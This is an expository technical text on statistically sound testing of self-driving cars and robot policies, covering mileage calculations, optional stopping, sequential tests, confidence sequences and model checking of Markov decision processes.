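The death rate on US roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

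This assumes perfect performance. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference. An 80% chance would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety before release by test-driving alone. Less serious events are easier to test because they are more common. For injuries, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate that the cars match the human rate.

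*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes this and other mileage calculations for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for clean runs. It applies only weakly to the figure of 5 billion miles, because a car with the assumed death rate would be involved in about 43 deaths over that distance.

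Zhao and colleagues object that the calculation ignores everything engineers know before the road test. In their example, the engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than a human driver and are 90% sure they have succeeded. For the other 10%, Zhao and colleagues assume the worst case, a car only just more dangerous than a human driver, because its danger would be the hardest to detect. The odds in favour of the car are then 9 to 1. Being 95% sure requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are only 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million clean miles. The smaller budget is justified only if the engineers have good reasons to be 90% sure.

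They also calculated how much testing a new version of the car needs. Suppose one version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are 99% sure that the next version is at least as safe, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. Developers of learned policies often retrain them during testing, so adding up the runs of different versions can overstate the evidence.

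By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. It did so while carrying passengers, which fits their conclusion that such a distance is out of reach before release. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they can't be used to test the death rate separately. They show about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Detecting a difference this large takes far fewer miles than detecting an improvement of 20%.

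Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with exact methods, including Clopper–Pearson, and adjusts the human crash rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without this adjustment, the two rates would come from different distributions of trips. These are the company's own data, but an independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

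### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed budget lets a laboratory know the cost before it starts and book the robot, staff and track. It also guarantees that testing will end, whereas Littlewood and Wright's procedure may never finish, because each failure adds to the required number of tests and the system may never be good enough. When the budget runs out, the tester has to report whatever the evidence supports, even if that is a disappointing interval.

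A third advantage is that the tester chooses the number of runs before seeing any results, as the formulas for clean runs and the Clopper–Pearson interval assume. In the reactor test, it was convenient to run the demands in groups, such as all pipe breaks together. The first failure in such a sequence might not have been the first in a random order, so the testers had to complete the whole set before drawing a conclusion from the total number of failures, which was valid evidence whatever the order.

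A tester planning a budget must also decide how many failures to allow. Suppose a policy fails once in 100,000 runs, and the tester wants to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000. A test of 29,956 runs that allows no failures would reject this good policy 26% of the time, while a test of about 47,400 runs that allows one failure would reject it about 8% of the time.

The tester must choose between these two tests in advance. Extending the shorter test to the longer one after a single failure gives a bad policy a second chance to pass. A policy whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time, although the tester would report 95% confidence.

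## May testers watch the results and stop early?

Testers may watch the results and stop early only if their method allows for it. An ordinary 95% interval is valid at one sample size, which the tester chooses before seeing any results. A tester who recalculates it after every run and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Deciding whether to continue after looking at the data is called optional stopping, and the methods that make it safe require extra runs or give wider intervals.

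Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, describes how easily the mistake happens. Someone has the records of a friend's daily games and wants to know whether a different strategy would do better. The confidence intervals for the two strategies overlap, so the person adds more games and checks again. The new intervals no longer have their stated confidence, because the first results determined how many games went into them.

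### Why looking again raises the error rate

Suppose two policies are equally good, and a tester uses a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. If the tester checks the results repeatedly at equal intervals and stops at the first apparent difference, the error rate rises to 14.2% with 5 checks, 37.4% with 100 and 53.0% with 1,000. Armitage and colleagues calculated these rates in 1969, and the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports them.

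After t runs, the average result typically differs from its true value by an amount proportional to 1/√t, and a 95% interval allows for about twice that amount. A tester might look at the results after 100 runs, 10,000 runs, a million runs and so on. At each new look, the earlier runs make up only 1% of the data, so the interval has almost a fresh 5% chance of missing the true value. After 14 looks, the chance of at least one miss is about 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. A wider interval only delays the problem, because the average will eventually differ from the true value by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√t.

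The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far the average strays from the true mean as runs accumulate. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that, as a result, intervals meant to hold at every sample size cannot shrink faster than √(log log t / t), where t is the number of runs. The log log t term grows very slowly, from 1.9 at a thousand runs to 2.6 at a million.

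### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A tester might try to avoid the problem by stopping once the results are precise enough, whether or not they look good. Under this rule, the tester calculates a normal interval after every run and stops when its margin is at most ε. Chow and Robbins showed in 1965 that the interval's true confidence approaches the stated level as ε approaches 0. For any particular ε, the true confidence can be below the stated level, so Budde and colleagues classify the rule as unsound.

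Stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough can mislead, because the interval's width depends on the estimated failure rate. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of runs, and the tester wants a margin of 0.05 and makes at least 30 runs. There is a 21% chance that the first 30 runs all succeed. The normal interval then has zero width, so the tester stops and estimates a failure rate of 0.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is sound for a fixed number of runs and does not shrink to zero, but it too is narrower when failures seem rare. With the same margin, the tester would stop after 36 runs without a failure, but a single failure would extend the test to 54 runs. Luck therefore influences which interval the tester reports, and Budde and colleagues found that this stopping rule is also unsound.

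A survey of statistical model checkers found ten tools that let the user choose a precision and then decide how many runs to make. Only two, Plasma Lab and SBIP, used a sound method. Both calculated the number of runs in advance from the Okamoto bound, so they never stop early. Two others used a rule that appears sound in practice but lacks a complete proof. The remaining six stopped in the style of Chow and Robbins.

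Budde and colleagues estimated expected rewards on 44 benchmark problems, repeating each procedure 5,000 times at a stated confidence of 95%. With the number of runs fixed at 1,000, the normal interval contained the correct value 90.8% of the time on its worst problem. With the Chow–Robbins rule, the worst figure was 72.3%. The rule still averaged 93.7% across the problems, so a user who tried it on only a few could easily miss the fault.

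### Planning the looks in advance

One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look. The statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten uncorrected looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The tester has to fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand. A similar correction exists for stopping once the estimate reaches a chosen precision, but Budde and colleagues report that it becomes very hard to calculate for tests of even 100 to 1,000 runs.

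Another remedy is to sample in two stages. The first stage gives a rough estimate of the failure rate, which the tester uses to calculate the size of the second. Suppose the tester wants a margin of error of one percentage point and allows a 5% chance of error in total, 1% for the first stage and 4% for the second. If 20 of the first 1,000 runs fail, a 99% interval for the failure rate is about 1.0% to 3.4%. Even at 3.4%, about 1,500 new runs are enough for the second stage. The total is about 2,500 runs, compared with the 9,701 needed with no information about the failure rate. *Sequential fixed width confidence intervals* (Asparouhov, 2000) develops two-stage and fully sequential procedures of this kind whose average number of runs is close to the theoretical minimum.

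### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A tester who only needs a verdict can use a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares two failure rates, one clearly acceptable and one clearly unacceptable. The range between them is the indifference region, where the tester accepts either verdict.

Suppose a failure rate of 1% is acceptable, a rate of 5% is unacceptable, and the error limit is 5% in each direction. The tester tracks the ratio of how likely the results are at a 5% failure rate to how likely they are at 1%.

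1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a clean run, multiply it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After a failure, multiply it by 0.05/0.01, which is 5.
3. Reject the policy if the ratio reaches 19, and accept it if the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise, make another run.

The limit of 19 comes from dividing 0.95 by 0.05. With these settings, a policy passes if its first 72 runs are clean, and each failure adds about 39 clean runs to that requirement. A policy that fails twice in its first eight runs is rejected.

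| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 113 |
| 2.5% | 54% | 158 |
| 5% | 5% | 79 |

A fixed test with the same error limits takes 181 runs and allows four failures. Wald's test needs fewer runs on average at all three failure rates, although a single test can last much longer than 181 runs. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that when the true failure rate is one of the two chosen in advance, no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average.

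The test passes a policy with a 2.5% failure rate about half the time. A pass is therefore evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but not that it is 1%. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound as long as users treat the indifference region as its margin of error.

### Betting against a claim

A more flexible family of tests measures evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler. To show that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of runs, the tester has the gambler bet against the hypothesis that it fails in 1% or more. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before every run that the policy won't fail. The odds must be set so that the gambler can't expect to profit if the hypothesis is true.

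One suitable bet multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.0091 after a clean run and by 0.1 after a failure. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. At higher failure rates, the gambler loses on average.

Under these conditions, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). For α = 0.05, the target is 20. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, stopping there would leave an average capital of more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible without a favourable bet because the starting capital is 1. Since the bound covers the whole sequence of runs, the tester can safely look after every run and stop whenever the capital reaches 20.

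With this bet, the tester can make the claim after 332 clean runs, compared with 299 for a fixed test. The 33 extra runs let the tester watch the results and continue after a failure, which would invalidate a fixed test that allows none. One failure raises the requirement to 586 clean runs. A fixed test that allows one failure needs only 473 runs, but the tester has to choose that number in advance.

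### Intervals that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence is the corresponding tool for a tester who wants an interval rather than a verdict. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it by a small change in the usual guarantee. Let p be the true failure rate and CI_t the interval after t runs. The first line below is the guarantee of ordinary 95% intervals, and the second is that of a confidence sequence:

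for all t: P(p is in CI_t) ≥ 0.95

P(for all t: p is in CI_t) ≥ 0.95

In the first line, each interval has its own 5% chance of missing p, so the chance that at least one misses can be far higher. In the second, "for all t" is inside the probability, so there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains p. The interval at which the tester stops therefore also has at least a 95% chance of containing p, whatever the reason for stopping.

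For results between 0 and 1, one of the formulas that Howard and colleagues derive becomes:

average ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α)) / t)

After 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, this confidence sequence has a margin of 0.065, about one and a half times the 0.043 that the Okamoto bound gives for a sample size fixed in advance. Howard and colleagues recommend other versions that must be computed numerically. One of them stays at most twice as wide as the ordinary normal interval while the sample size grows by a factor of 100,000.

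Part of this extra width is needed only to keep the guarantee valid at sample sizes that nobody will ever reach. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) describes confidence sequences that stay close to the fixed-sample bound over a range chosen in advance. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) drop the guarantee beyond a chosen maximum sample size, which makes the intervals narrower. The tester may look at the results as often as desired between sample sizes m and Δ × m. With Δ = 1 this is an ordinary confidence interval, and as Δ grows without limit it becomes a confidence sequence.

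The tester can also choose when the intervals are narrowest. One version, related to Pocock's design for clinical trials, is narrower for most of the permitted range. Another, related to the O'Brien–Fleming design, is narrower near the end and suits a tester who expects to use most of the budget. Both are approximations that are accurate only when m is large, so they are risky for a robot policy with 20 or 30 runs, especially if failures are rare.

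### Comparing robot policies

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test of whether a new robot policy is better than an old one. STEP compares the two policies by their numbers of successes, and the tester sets an error limit and a maximum number of runs per policy.

STEP divides the allowed error equally among the possible stopping points. With a limit of 5% and at most 50 runs per policy, each step adds 0.1 percentage points. Before testing begins, a program calculates how likely each pair of success counts would be if the two policies were equally good. For each step, it then marks the pairs that will stop the test, choosing as many as possible while keeping the total chance of a false alarm within the error allowed up to that step. During the test, the researcher only has to check whether the current pair is marked.

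Snyder and colleagues checked the error rate by simulating 400 test sequences for each of 45 worst-case settings with no real improvement, allowing up to 500 runs per policy. STEP's error rate stayed within its 5% limit, while a standard fixed-sample test exceeded that limit when applied after every run.

They also replayed recorded hardware runs to see when STEP would have stopped. In a towel-folding task, the old policy succeeded in 56% of 50 runs and the new one in 92%. STEP needed 19 runs of each policy to detect the difference. With the maximum set to 500 runs instead of 50, it needed 23, only four more. Both counts come from one recorded order of results, and another order would give somewhat different counts.

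STEP saved no runs when policies performed similarly. Two policies that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 runs, and STEP reached no decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a gap of this size would take up to about 500 runs per policy. They stress that failing to reach a decision doesn't show that two policies are equally good.

Knowing the maximum number of runs in advance helped most when the comparison was difficult. On three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 runs per policy, compared with 554 for a betting-type test without a maximum and 578 for a method based on large-sample approximations.

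STEP can only use success or failure, so it treats a robot that completes 90% of a task like one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, a betting test for graded scores between 0 and 1. After each pair of runs, it updates the capital X as follows:

new X = X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

The size of the bet, ξ, lies between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts it using only earlier results. If ξ is 0.5, the capital grows by 50% when the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and it halves when the opposite happens. Eight favourable results with no unfavourable ones are enough to reach 20. If the new policy is no better, Ville's inequality limits the chance of declaring it better to 5%. The paper's main theorem words this as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better once the test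 has declared it better. Ville's inequality does not establish that, because that probability also depends on how often the new policies researchers test are actually better.

The paper compared a policy trained on many tasks and then refined for one with a policy trained on that task alone.

| Setting | Total runs, fixed budget | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
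| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five hardware tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Most of the improvement over STEP came from the graded scores. An older betting method using the same scores needed 604 runs in simulation and 260 on hardware, about as many as N-SCORE. Graded scores also measure something different from completion rate, since a policy that gets further on average may still complete fewer tasks. Testers who need to know how often a policy fails outright still have to count failures.

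Comparing many policies is harder because all the pairs must share one error limit. Fifteen policies form 105 pairs, and dividing a 10% limit equally among them leaves less than 0.1% for each. AnyRank, the ranking method of Badithela and colleagues, also starts by dividing the limit, but after deciding a pair, it gives that pair's share to the undecided pairs. They tested it on more than 7,000 recorded runs of over 20 policies. In a comparison of four policies, it needed about half as many hardware runs as equal division. The saving was much smaller in a simulation with 20 policies and at most 500 runs per policy, where AnyRank decided 182 of 190 pairs with 9,075 runs and equal division decided 175 with 9,220.

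RoboArena, a public robot benchmark, instead uses a Bradley–Terry model, which calculates a score for every policy from pairwise preferences and always produces a complete ranking. Badithela and colleagues found that such rankings could reverse as data accumulated. In one version, adding other policies to the comparison reversed the order of two policies whose own data had not changed. AnyRank leaves policies tied if the evidence is too weak to separate them.

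### An automated loop that keeps checking

Optional stopping is especially easy when a program does the testing, because it can check the results thousands of times. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent repeatedly retrains a robot policy, tests the new version and decides whether to promote it to current best. Yu simulated this decision 200,000 times, setting the current policy's success rate at 56.5% and checking the results after every 100 runs, up to 1,200. A false promotion occurs when the agent promotes a version that is no better than the current one.

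| Rule | Rate of false promotions | Chance of detecting an 8-point improvement | Average runs to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look after 100 runs, promote if at least 12 points better | 0.049 | 0.31 | 100 |
| Ordinary test repeated at every look | 0.161 | not reported | not reported |
| Betting test | 0.003 | 0.61 | 920 |
| Mixture of sequential probability ratio tests | 0.007 | 0.86 | 700 |

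Repeating the ordinary test produced false promotions at about three times its stated rate of 5%. The two valid tests stayed far below 5%. The last test averages Wald's ratio over many possible sizes of improvement, so the tester doesn't have to guess the size.

The guarantee of the valid tests depends on how the runs are organised. Yu's simulation assumed that chance disturbances affect both policies equally, which is roughly true if the policies start from the same situations at the same time. When Yu simulated disturbances that affected only one policy, every rule that updates its evidence run by run, including the betting test, had too high a rate of false promotions, between 11.8% and 50.5%. This could happen in a laboratory if someone tests the old policy on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and a camera moves in between.

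Reporting the best of many results introduces another error. In an earlier 27-round training campaign, the version recorded as best had scored 63%, but repeated testing over 1,200 runs put its success rate at 56.5%. Even with a valid stopping rule, the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high, so the chosen policy needs a fresh test.

### When early stopping saves runs

Early stopping saves the most runs when the difference is large and nobody knew this beforehand, as in the towel-folding task. It also helps reject bad policies quickly. For example, Wald's test rejects a policy with a 5% failure rate after 79 runs on average, less than half as many as the fixed test requires.

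When the tester already knows what size of difference to look for, a fixed budget can work as well as a sequential test. Yu's best sequential test needed 700 runs on average to detect an 8-point improvement 86% of the time. A single test planned for this difference would need about 550 runs per policy for the same detection rate, with a false-promotion rate of 5%. The sequential test needed more runs partly because it made far fewer false promotions than it was allowed to. The fixed test would be a poor choice if the true improvement were 25 points, because most of its runs would be unnecessary, or 3 points, because it would probably miss the improvement.

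A fixed budget also loses nothing if all the results arrive together, for instance from a simulator that runs hundreds of copies in parallel.

Stopping early also cannot reduce the number of clean runs needed to show that failures are rare. A fixed test needs 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in less than 1% of runs. Any method that certified this after fewer clean runs would have a more than 5% chance of passing a policy that fails in exactly 1% of runs, however it analysed the results.

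## What changes when the environment's probabilities must be learned from samples?

The optimistic and pessimistic estimates assume that the tester knows the probability of every slip and gust of wind. A tester who doesn't know these probabilities can estimate them by trying actions and counting what happens, but a result calculated from estimated probabilities is a statistical claim rather than a proof.

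Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the usual procedure as a loop of three steps:

1. Sample: run the system and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
2. Infer: turn the counts into a confidence interval for every transition probability.
3. Solve: calculate the lowest and highest values that probabilities within these intervals could produce.

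The loop stops when the two values differ by less than ε. In most research on this loop, the two values are bounds on the highest probability with which any policy could reach a goal.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives an example in which an action leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5, unknown to the tester. In five tries, the action leads to the goal once and to the dead end four times. With a 10% chance of error allowed for each probability, the margin is 0.48. The dead end therefore has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the goal has a probability of at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05, and the interval for the goal is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Brázdil and colleagues had already proved that such guarantees are possible, but their method would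 have needed more than a billion steps before its first update in this example.

The final claim has the form "within ε, with confidence γ". With γ = 0.95, up to one analysis in 20 may give an interval that misses the true value, and the guarantee does not limit by how much.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that precise estimates of the transition probabilities do not guarantee a precise final value. If a robot stuck in mud has a chance of getting free and a chance of breaking down at each step, and both lie between 0.0001 and 0.0009, the probability that it eventually breaks down could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The tester therefore has to apply the stopping test to the final values.

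### Why reusing the confidence breaks the guarantee

Kueffner and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier methods they list use the full allowed error again in every round. The tester continues until the interval looks narrow enough, which is optional stopping. The methods' correctness proofs assume that the interval is no more likely to be wrong when the loop stops than in any other round.

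A four-state model shows why this assumption can fail. From the start state, a run moves to a middle state with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The middle state always leads to the goal, so the probability of reaching the goal is p. Suppose p and ε are both 0.3, and the tester doesn't know p.

The program estimates both steps and multiplies their intervals. Suppose it samples the start state repeatedly but rarely samples the middle state, so the interval for the second step stays at 0 to 1. The product then runs from 0 to U, where U is the upper end of the first interval. The loop stops when this width falls below ε, that is, when U < 0.3. Because 0.3 is the true probability, the loop can stop only when its interval is wrong. By the law of the iterated logarithm, U will eventually fall below 0.3 with probability 1. The confidence in the final answer is therefore zero, even though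 each interval may have had 97.5% confidence at its own sample size.

The example is extreme. A program that completed every run would sample the middle state in about 30% of runs. A program built with the information that the middle state has only one successor would not need to estimate the second step, although Kueffner and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of failure there would make the estimate necessary.

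The wait could also be very long. With the Okamoto bound and an error of 2.5% for each step, the observed rate after 1,000 samples would have to be below 0.253 for the loop to stop. The swings the law describes exceed this margin only after about 10^80 samples. Kueffner and colleagues found no case of existing programs that use this bound failing reliably. The mistake invalidates the proofs, but it doesn't show that the published results are wrong. Tighter intervals leave less room for such mistakes, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is known to be unsound when a tester uses it this way.

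### Dividing the error over rounds

Ashok and colleagues had avoided the mistake by giving the first round half of the allowed error probability, the second a quarter, and so on. These shares never add up to more than the total, so the probability that any interval in any round is wrong stays within the allowed limit. But if the rounds are evenly spaced, the widths of the intervals do not approach zero, however many samples are collected.

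To see why, suppose each round adds b samples of an action and the total allowed error is α. In round i, the tester has b × i samples and an error of α/2^i, so the Okamoto margin is:

margin = √(ln(2 × 2^i / α) / (2 × b × i)) = √((i × ln 2 + ln(2/α)) / (2 × b × i))

The numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to i, so the margin never falls below its limit of √(ln 2 / (2b)), which is 0.059 for b = 100. If round i instead receives a share proportional to 1/i², the numerator grows only with the logarithm of i, and the margin shrinks to zero. The table compares the two for α = 0.05.

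| Round | Samples so far | Margin if the error halves every round | Margin if the error shrinks as 1/i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.148 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.059 | 0.009 |

In their experiments, Ashok and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per round and halved the allowed error probability each round. An action that came up once in 100 simulations would have gained about 100 samples per round, so its margin could never have fallen below 0.059. Their proof that the loop ends uses a different schedule, which requires infeasibly many simulations.

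Halving works if each round doubles the total number of samples. But the tester must then wait longer for each check, even if the data would already justify stopping.

### Dividing the error over actions first

Kueffner and colleagues first divide the allowed error among the state–action pairs, rather than among rounds of sampling. They then give each pair a confidence sequence, whose bounds hold at every sample size at once. Dividing the error over rounds treats each round as a separate experiment, even though each round includes all the samples from earlier ones. Confidence sequences take this overlap into account. They also let the program recalculate after every sample and use the latest values to choose which actions to try next.

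Dividing the error among many pairs increases the number of samples needed by less than one might expect. The slippery floor has 1,372 state–action pairs, and a forward move can lead to five different states. If the tester divides an error of 5% equally among these possibilities, the Okamoto margin for 1,000 samples of an action rises from 0.043 to 0.079. Restoring the old margin takes about 3.4 times as many samples. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid some of this increase by assigning less of the error, or none, where the model's structure makes an estimate unnecessary. Together with better intervals, this reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

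ValueTest, the best of the new methods, tests whole sets of probabilities for an action's next states instead of estimating each probability separately. It treats each set as a hypothesis and bets against it. Before every sample, the program uses earlier samples to predict the probability of each next state. After the sample, it multiplies its capital by the predicted probability of the state that occurred, divided by that state's probability under the hypothesis. For instance, if the hypothesis gives a slip a probability of 0.2 and the prediction is 0.3, the capital is multiplied by 1.5 after a slip and by 0.875 otherwise. The bet is fair if the hypothesis is true. The program rejects a hypothesis when the capital from betting against it gets high enough, then finds the lowest and highest average value of the next state among the remaining hypotheses. The allowed error probability doesn't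 have to be divided among the possible next states, which helps most when there are many of them.

### How many samples the repair saves

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 15 standard models with 62 to 345,120 states. They ran each method ten times per model, for at most two minutes per run. For each model, they divided the number of samples a method needed by the number the best method needed. A method's score was the geometric mean of these ratios over all models, so a score of 1 would mean the method was the best on every model.

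| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| Growing rounds, error shrinking as 1/i² (three kinds of interval) | 5.9 to 8.6 |
| Doubling rounds, error halving (three kinds of interval) | 19 to 23 |
| Corrected version of the method of Ashok and colleagues | 50 |

Averaged in this way over all models, the older method needed 50 times as many samples as the best method and nearly 40 times as many as ValueTest. The ratio varied by model. On a model of computers sharing a network channel, the older method needed about 18 times as many samples as ValueTest (about 390,000 versus about 21,000).

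These figures depend partly on the time limit, because a method that ran out of time received twice the sample count of the worst method. ValueTest ran out of time on one model, and without that model its score would be 1.1. The required precision also varied widely, and for one wireless network an interval could be almost 0.9 wide and still count as precise enough. The scores measure only the number of samples, not how often each method's intervals were correct.

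### What the tester must know in advance

These methods assume that the tester knows which next states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. This is the middle of three levels of knowledge:

- If the tester knows all the probabilities, the bounds are certain and no sampling is necessary.
- If the tester knows only which transitions are possible, sampling gives a result within ε at confidence γ. A verdict with δ = 1 still needs no samples, because it depends only on whether the policy can reach danger at all.
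- If the tester knows neither, no finite number of samples can support a general guarantee about runs of unlimited length.

A coin illustrates the last case. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all on each toss, and 0 if the coin has two tails. A long run of tails can't rule out a very small chance of heads, so a tester who has seen only tails can't tell whether that probability is 0 or 1.

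Knowing a lower bound p_min on all non-zero probabilities solves this problem. If an action can lead out of a set of states, it does so with probability at least p_min, so the chance that n samples of the action all miss this exit is at most (1 − p_min)^n. On the slippery floor, where p_min = 1/9, 87 samples per state–action pair would reduce the total chance of overlooking an exit to 5%. If p_min were 0.001, each pair would need about 10,200 samples.

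Ashok and colleagues measured the effect of this missing information on 16 benchmark problems, some of them two-player games. With the number of next states given for each action, the program's interval was less than 0.1 wide after 30 minutes on all 16 problems. With only p_min given, the interval was that narrow on six problems and did not narrow at all on five. The correct widths should be somewhat larger, since Kueffner and colleagues found that the original code did not divide the error probability properly.

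Assuming a minimum transition probability is realistic for some systems, such as chemical reactions with known limits on their rates. For others, such as machines with uncertain error rates, engineers may find it easier to list the possible transitions than to justify a minimum probability.

Another option is to guess p_min. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for the best policy using a p_min of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and reduces ε and the allowed error in the same way. With probability 1, it eventually produces only optimal policies. When this happens depends on the true p_min and on how much worse the second-best policy is. Both are unknown, so the method doesn't give the tester a stopping rule.

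### Testing a fixed policy

Even when the policy is fixed, a tester still needs a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples can show that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. In their counterexample, the policy moves from one state to the target with a tiny probability q and otherwise stays in that state. Until a tester sees the move to the target, the samples look the same as those from a model in which the policy is stuck forever. Seeing it with 95% probability takes 2,995 samples if q = 0.001 and about 3 million if q is one in a million. Because q could be even smaller, no number of samples based only on the size of the model and the confidence level is always enough.

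With a known p_min, a tester can learn a certificate, which here gives each state a number that falls on average with every step the system takes until it reaches the target. One example is the expected number of remaining steps. But numbers computed from an estimated model may be wrong. If p_min is 0.1 and some states are ten steps from the target, the proof requires the errors in all the estimated probabilities to add up to less than about 10^-14.

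This requirement may be far too strict. Akshay and colleagues slightly changed the probabilities in seven models, and the certificate remained valid in all seven, although even a less demanding condition held in only four. They did not learn these models from samples, so the experiment does not show how many samples a tester would need.

For many questions about a fixed policy, the tester can sample whole runs and count how many end badly, without learning the transition probabilities. This works because there is no choice of action left to optimise. Only one probability has to be estimated, so a single confidence sequence can use the entire allowed error probability. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states.

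Learning the transitions also lets the tester reuse samples after the policy is retrained, because the environment's probabilities stay the same. The samples give bounds for every state the tester has sampled well enough, and they can reveal rare failures that consist of more common events. Suppose a robot falls only after three slips in a row, each with probability 0.01. About 5,000 samples of each transition where a slip can happen would typically show that each slip has a probability below 0.015, so the robot falls with probability below 0.015³, or about 3.4 in a million. Showing this with whole runs would take almost 890,000 runs without a fall. The shortcut works only if the tester can place the robot in the right states and the model's states include everything that makes one slip more likely after another.

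Each run also has to end. If there is a step limit, the tester stops the run there. Without one, a run counts as safe only once it has entered a set of states that it can't leave and that contains no dangerous states. Budde and colleagues explain that a program can detect such sets statistically if it knows a lower bound such as p_min, but it must remember the states it has visited and reserve part of the allowed error for these checks. In most standard benchmarks, each such set is a single state, which is easy to recognise. A patrol robot that keeps circling never settles in a single state, so even after 10,000 safe steps, a tester without a lower bound can't rule out an eventual crash.

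## What does it show when a search for failures ends without finding one?

In random testing, most runs test situations that a good policy handles easily. A guided search uses earlier results or knowledge of the task to choose situations in which the policy is more likely to fail. If the search finds no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search is at finding failures, which can't be judged from the number of tests alone.

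### How guided searches work

Fuzzing is a technique from software testing that runs a program on many slightly altered inputs. MDPFuzz, the fuzzer that Mazouni and colleagues re-examined, applies it to policies by altering the situation in which a run starts:

1. Run the policy from random starting situations and store these in a pool.
2. Pick a situation from the pool, favouring those in which a small change has a large effect on the total reward.
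3. Change it slightly and run the policy from there.
4. If the policy fails, record the failure. Otherwise, add the new situation to the pool if the reward fell or the run passed through unfamiliar states.
5. Return to step 2 while the budget lasts.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) introduces STARLA, an evolutionary search over a population of whole runs. STARLA joins the beginning of one run to the end of another at states that the policy treats alike, and also alters single states. It keeps runs with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions that the policy chose by a narrow margin. Some of the joined runs are impossible, so STARLA executes the final candidates to check them. On a pole-balancing task, it found 2,861 failing runs with a budget of 6,941, while random testing found 2,291. That policy failed in a third of random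 runs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well STARLA finds rare failures.

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) tested policies for the video game Super Mario Bros. near dangerous states. They found these states with a simpler search, which tries actions until it reaches the goal and backtracks whenever the character dies. The points on the successful path that it had to backtrack to are called boundary states, where a wrong action can make death unavoidable. Each test replays the path to a boundary state, or to a point just before or after it, and then lets the policy play for 40 steps. In the basic tests, the safest policy failed 10% of the time and the least safe failed 38% of the time.

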